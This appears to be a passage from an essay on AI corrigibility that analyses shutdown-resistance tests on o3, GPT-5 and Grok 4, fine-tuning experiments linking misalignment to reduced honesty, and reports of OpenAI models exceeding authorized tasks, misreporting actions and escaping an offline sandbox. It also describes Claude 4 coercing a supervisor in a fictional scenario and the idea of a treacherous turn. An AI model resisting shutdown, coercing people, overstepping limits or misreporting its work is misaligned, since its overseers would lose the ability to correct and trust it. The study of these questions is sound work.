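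Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Nobody had told them to allow the shutdown, so this shows little except that they kept working on the task they had been given. The more interesting results come from adding such an instruction to the user's message:

| Instruction in the user's message | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
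| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

(Thorstad gives the results of the two stronger instructions only for Grok 4.)

One plain instruction was enough for GPT-5 and nearly enough for o3. Its placement also mattered. Developers can put standing instructions in a "system prompt", which a model receives before anything the user writes. Schlatter et al. were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. In some conditions, a model interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

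A corrigible agent, as Soares and colleagues defined it, would tolerate shutdown wherever the request appeared and however its makers phrased it. Several of these models fail that standard. But the test covers only part of this requirement and none of the definition's other three.

### Resistance or confusion?

The models' two instructions conflicted, since they could not both finish the problems and let the script stop them. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether this conflict explained the result. They tested three leading models, and resistance disappeared when they added an explanation of how to comply to the strongest version of the instruction to allow shutdown. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

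The second result is strong evidence that the models were not trying to survive. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted more after learning that it would be wiped, but these models stopped resisting.

This evidence counts less clearly against the argument from Omohundro and Soares. In that argument, a machine needs only an unfinished task to have a reason to resist, not a wish to survive, and the models in these tests had unfinished tasks. But a machine that maximizes a fixed goal with no term for its makers' wishes would understand a clearer instruction and still resist. Most of these models complied once they could tell what people wanted. They behaved more as if they had two instructions from the same people and guessed wrongly which took priority.

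Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown should go ahead even at the expense of the task removed most of the ambiguity, but only reduced its rate of shutdown resistance from 72% to 67%. Telling it that the shutdown took priority over everything else reduced the rate to 2%. The model seems to have understood the instruction each time but given it too little weight until the wording became extreme. This fits Harms's worry about priorities that come from training fairly well.

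Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The tests involve a single task, nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, and most of the resistance comes from one of the thirteen models. He reads the results for the other twelve as possible evidence against widespread resistance. That may be too generous, given the effect of moving an instruction to the system prompt, but he is right that the tests provide little evidence about catastrophes. The three most resistant models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

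In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in its own testing. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

### If both fail at once

Corrigibility is needed as a safeguard only when the machine's values are wrong, so the failure rate that matters is the one in those cases. Suppose the values are wrong with probability 0.3 and corrigibility fails with probability 0.2. If the two failures are independent, they coincide 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. If corrigibility instead fails in 60% of the cases where the values are wrong, they coincide 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the time, even though its overall failure rate is still 20%.

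| | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility fails, all cases | 20% | 20% |
| Corrigibility fails when values are right | 20% | about 3% |
| Corrigibility fails when values are wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Both fail | 6% | 18% |

If developers tested mainly on machines with good values, the linked safeguard would look better than the independent one, working about 97% of the time compared with 80%. But it would work only 40% of the time on machines with bad values, which are the cases it is meant for.

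The difference also affects the plan of repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 70% chance of producing the right values and people can try as often as they like, the chance that the series ends in an uncorrected failure is about 8% if failures are independent and 20% if they are linked. The earlier calculations already included this dependence, because they used the chance of correcting a machine whose goal had turned out wrong.

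In 2015, Soares warned that a bug in a superintelligent agent's value system could be catastrophic, "especially if the bug caused the agent to resist correction". In the mathematical model in *Corrigibility*, however, the programmers write the utility function U_N and the rule for the button separately, so an omission in U_N leaves the rule intact. For example, leaving checkers out of the chess robot's goal does not affect the compensating term.

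Language models don't separate values from deference to developers in this way. A single training process sets the model's billions of parameters, and whatever values and deference the model has both come from those parameters. If a set of examples or a flawed reward pushes the model in a bad direction, there is no obvious reason its willingness to accept correction would be unaffected.

### Evidence that the failures are linked

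The Llama experiment comes closest to a measurement. Honesty towards the programmers is part of corrigibility, because people can't correct what a machine hides from them. Although the fine-tuning data concerned money, it raised the share of misaligned answers by about 41 percentage points and lowered honesty by about 10. Steering towards honesty then reduced the misaligned answers as well. So a change aimed at one of the two also affected the other, for worse in the first case and for better in the second.

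The link was far from complete. Honesty fell much less than general alignment, though it was only 56% before anyone tampered with the model. After steering, honesty was well above its original level, while a fifth or more of the answers were still misaligned. A model can apparently become quite honest and still behave badly, which is roughly the combination a safeguard needs. These numbers don't measure how such a model would respond to a shutdown request.

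Zhang and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They compared how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations for prompts like those in the training data and for the unrelated evaluation questions. The two sets of changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree. If narrow training shifts the model in much the same direction whatever the question, it could also shift the model's answers to "may I switch you off?", though the evaluation measured broad alignment rather than answers to that question.

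Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether models that resist correction also have faulty values. In a fictional office scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues devised in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 tried to coerce a supervisor into cancelling its shutdown, which was both unethical and a way of resisting correction. Grok 4, which resisted most stubbornly in the Palisade tests, is also a model that other researchers consider unusually risky, according to Thorstad. By contrast, o3 and GPT-5 resisted at high rates when they had no instruction about shutdown, but adding a one-sentence instruction nearly or entirely stopped them. Their resistance looks like a misjudgement about priorities, which could happen without any fault in their values.

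The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra suggest another common cause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorized actions. The article also says that the UK AI Security Institute found an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks in simulations. Training a system to overcome obstacles may make it less likely to respect limits, since limits are also obstacles. Yudkowsky predicted something like this when he called corrigibility anti-natural. But newspaper accounts of one company's tests, without rates or methods, can't show that persistence was the cause.

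On Christiano's more hopeful view, good values and corrigibility should succeed together in machines that predict their overseers' wishes. The table above already includes this benefit, since the linked safeguard almost never fails when the values are right, but the link does not help when the values are wrong.

Researchers could properly estimate the link between misalignment and shutdown resistance by fine-tuning many copies of a model on different narrow data sets, scoring each copy for misalignment, and giving them all the same shutdown test with clear instructions. If the most misaligned copies resisted most, that would show training had not produced an independent safeguard. If resistance stayed near zero in all copies, the 2015 hope for a safeguard that works even when the goal is wrong would have some empirical support.

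Safeguards outside the model can give developers some independence. On 20 September 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training got onto the internet, although OpenAI had designed it to work offline. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company said that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI stopped the agent without its cooperation, as developers could with the software of 2015. The delay is still a concern, because an agent that works much faster than people can do a great deal in two and a half hours.

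### What language models leave untested

The agents in the 2014–2015 papers maximize a fixed utility function. Today's language models probably don't. Adding one sentence about priorities cut Grok 4's resistance from 67% to 2%, but such a sentence could not have changed the chess robot's utility function. The behaviour of language models, good or bad, therefore doesn't refute or confirm the theorems about utility maximizers. It remains open whether further training will make such systems more like maximizers, as Omohundro expected of machines that can rewrite themselves.

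A model may allow itself to be shut down in a test because it has nothing to gain by resisting, as in the early stage of a treacherous turn. GPT-5's 0% rate of shutdown resistance is what we would expect if it accepts correction, but also if it behaves well only when it suspects a test. The result is therefore limited evidence that GPT-5 accepts correction, though this does not mean that GPT-5 is likely to be scheming.

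Failures are more informative. The Palisade tests show that a system with no evident drive to survive can still obstruct its own shutdown because it is in the middle of a task. The fine-tuning experiments show that a system can become less honest while keeping what it has learned about honesty. In 2015 both were theoretical arguments. Each has now been demonstrated at least once, in systems much weaker than the ones the arguments were about.

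The condition about successors, which utility indifference failed to meet, is harder to examine with such tests because a model taking a mathematics quiz with a shutdown script has no opportunity to build a successor. Researchers could test the condition more directly by asking a model to write or train another system, without mentioning the shutdown mechanism, and checking whether the new system had one.
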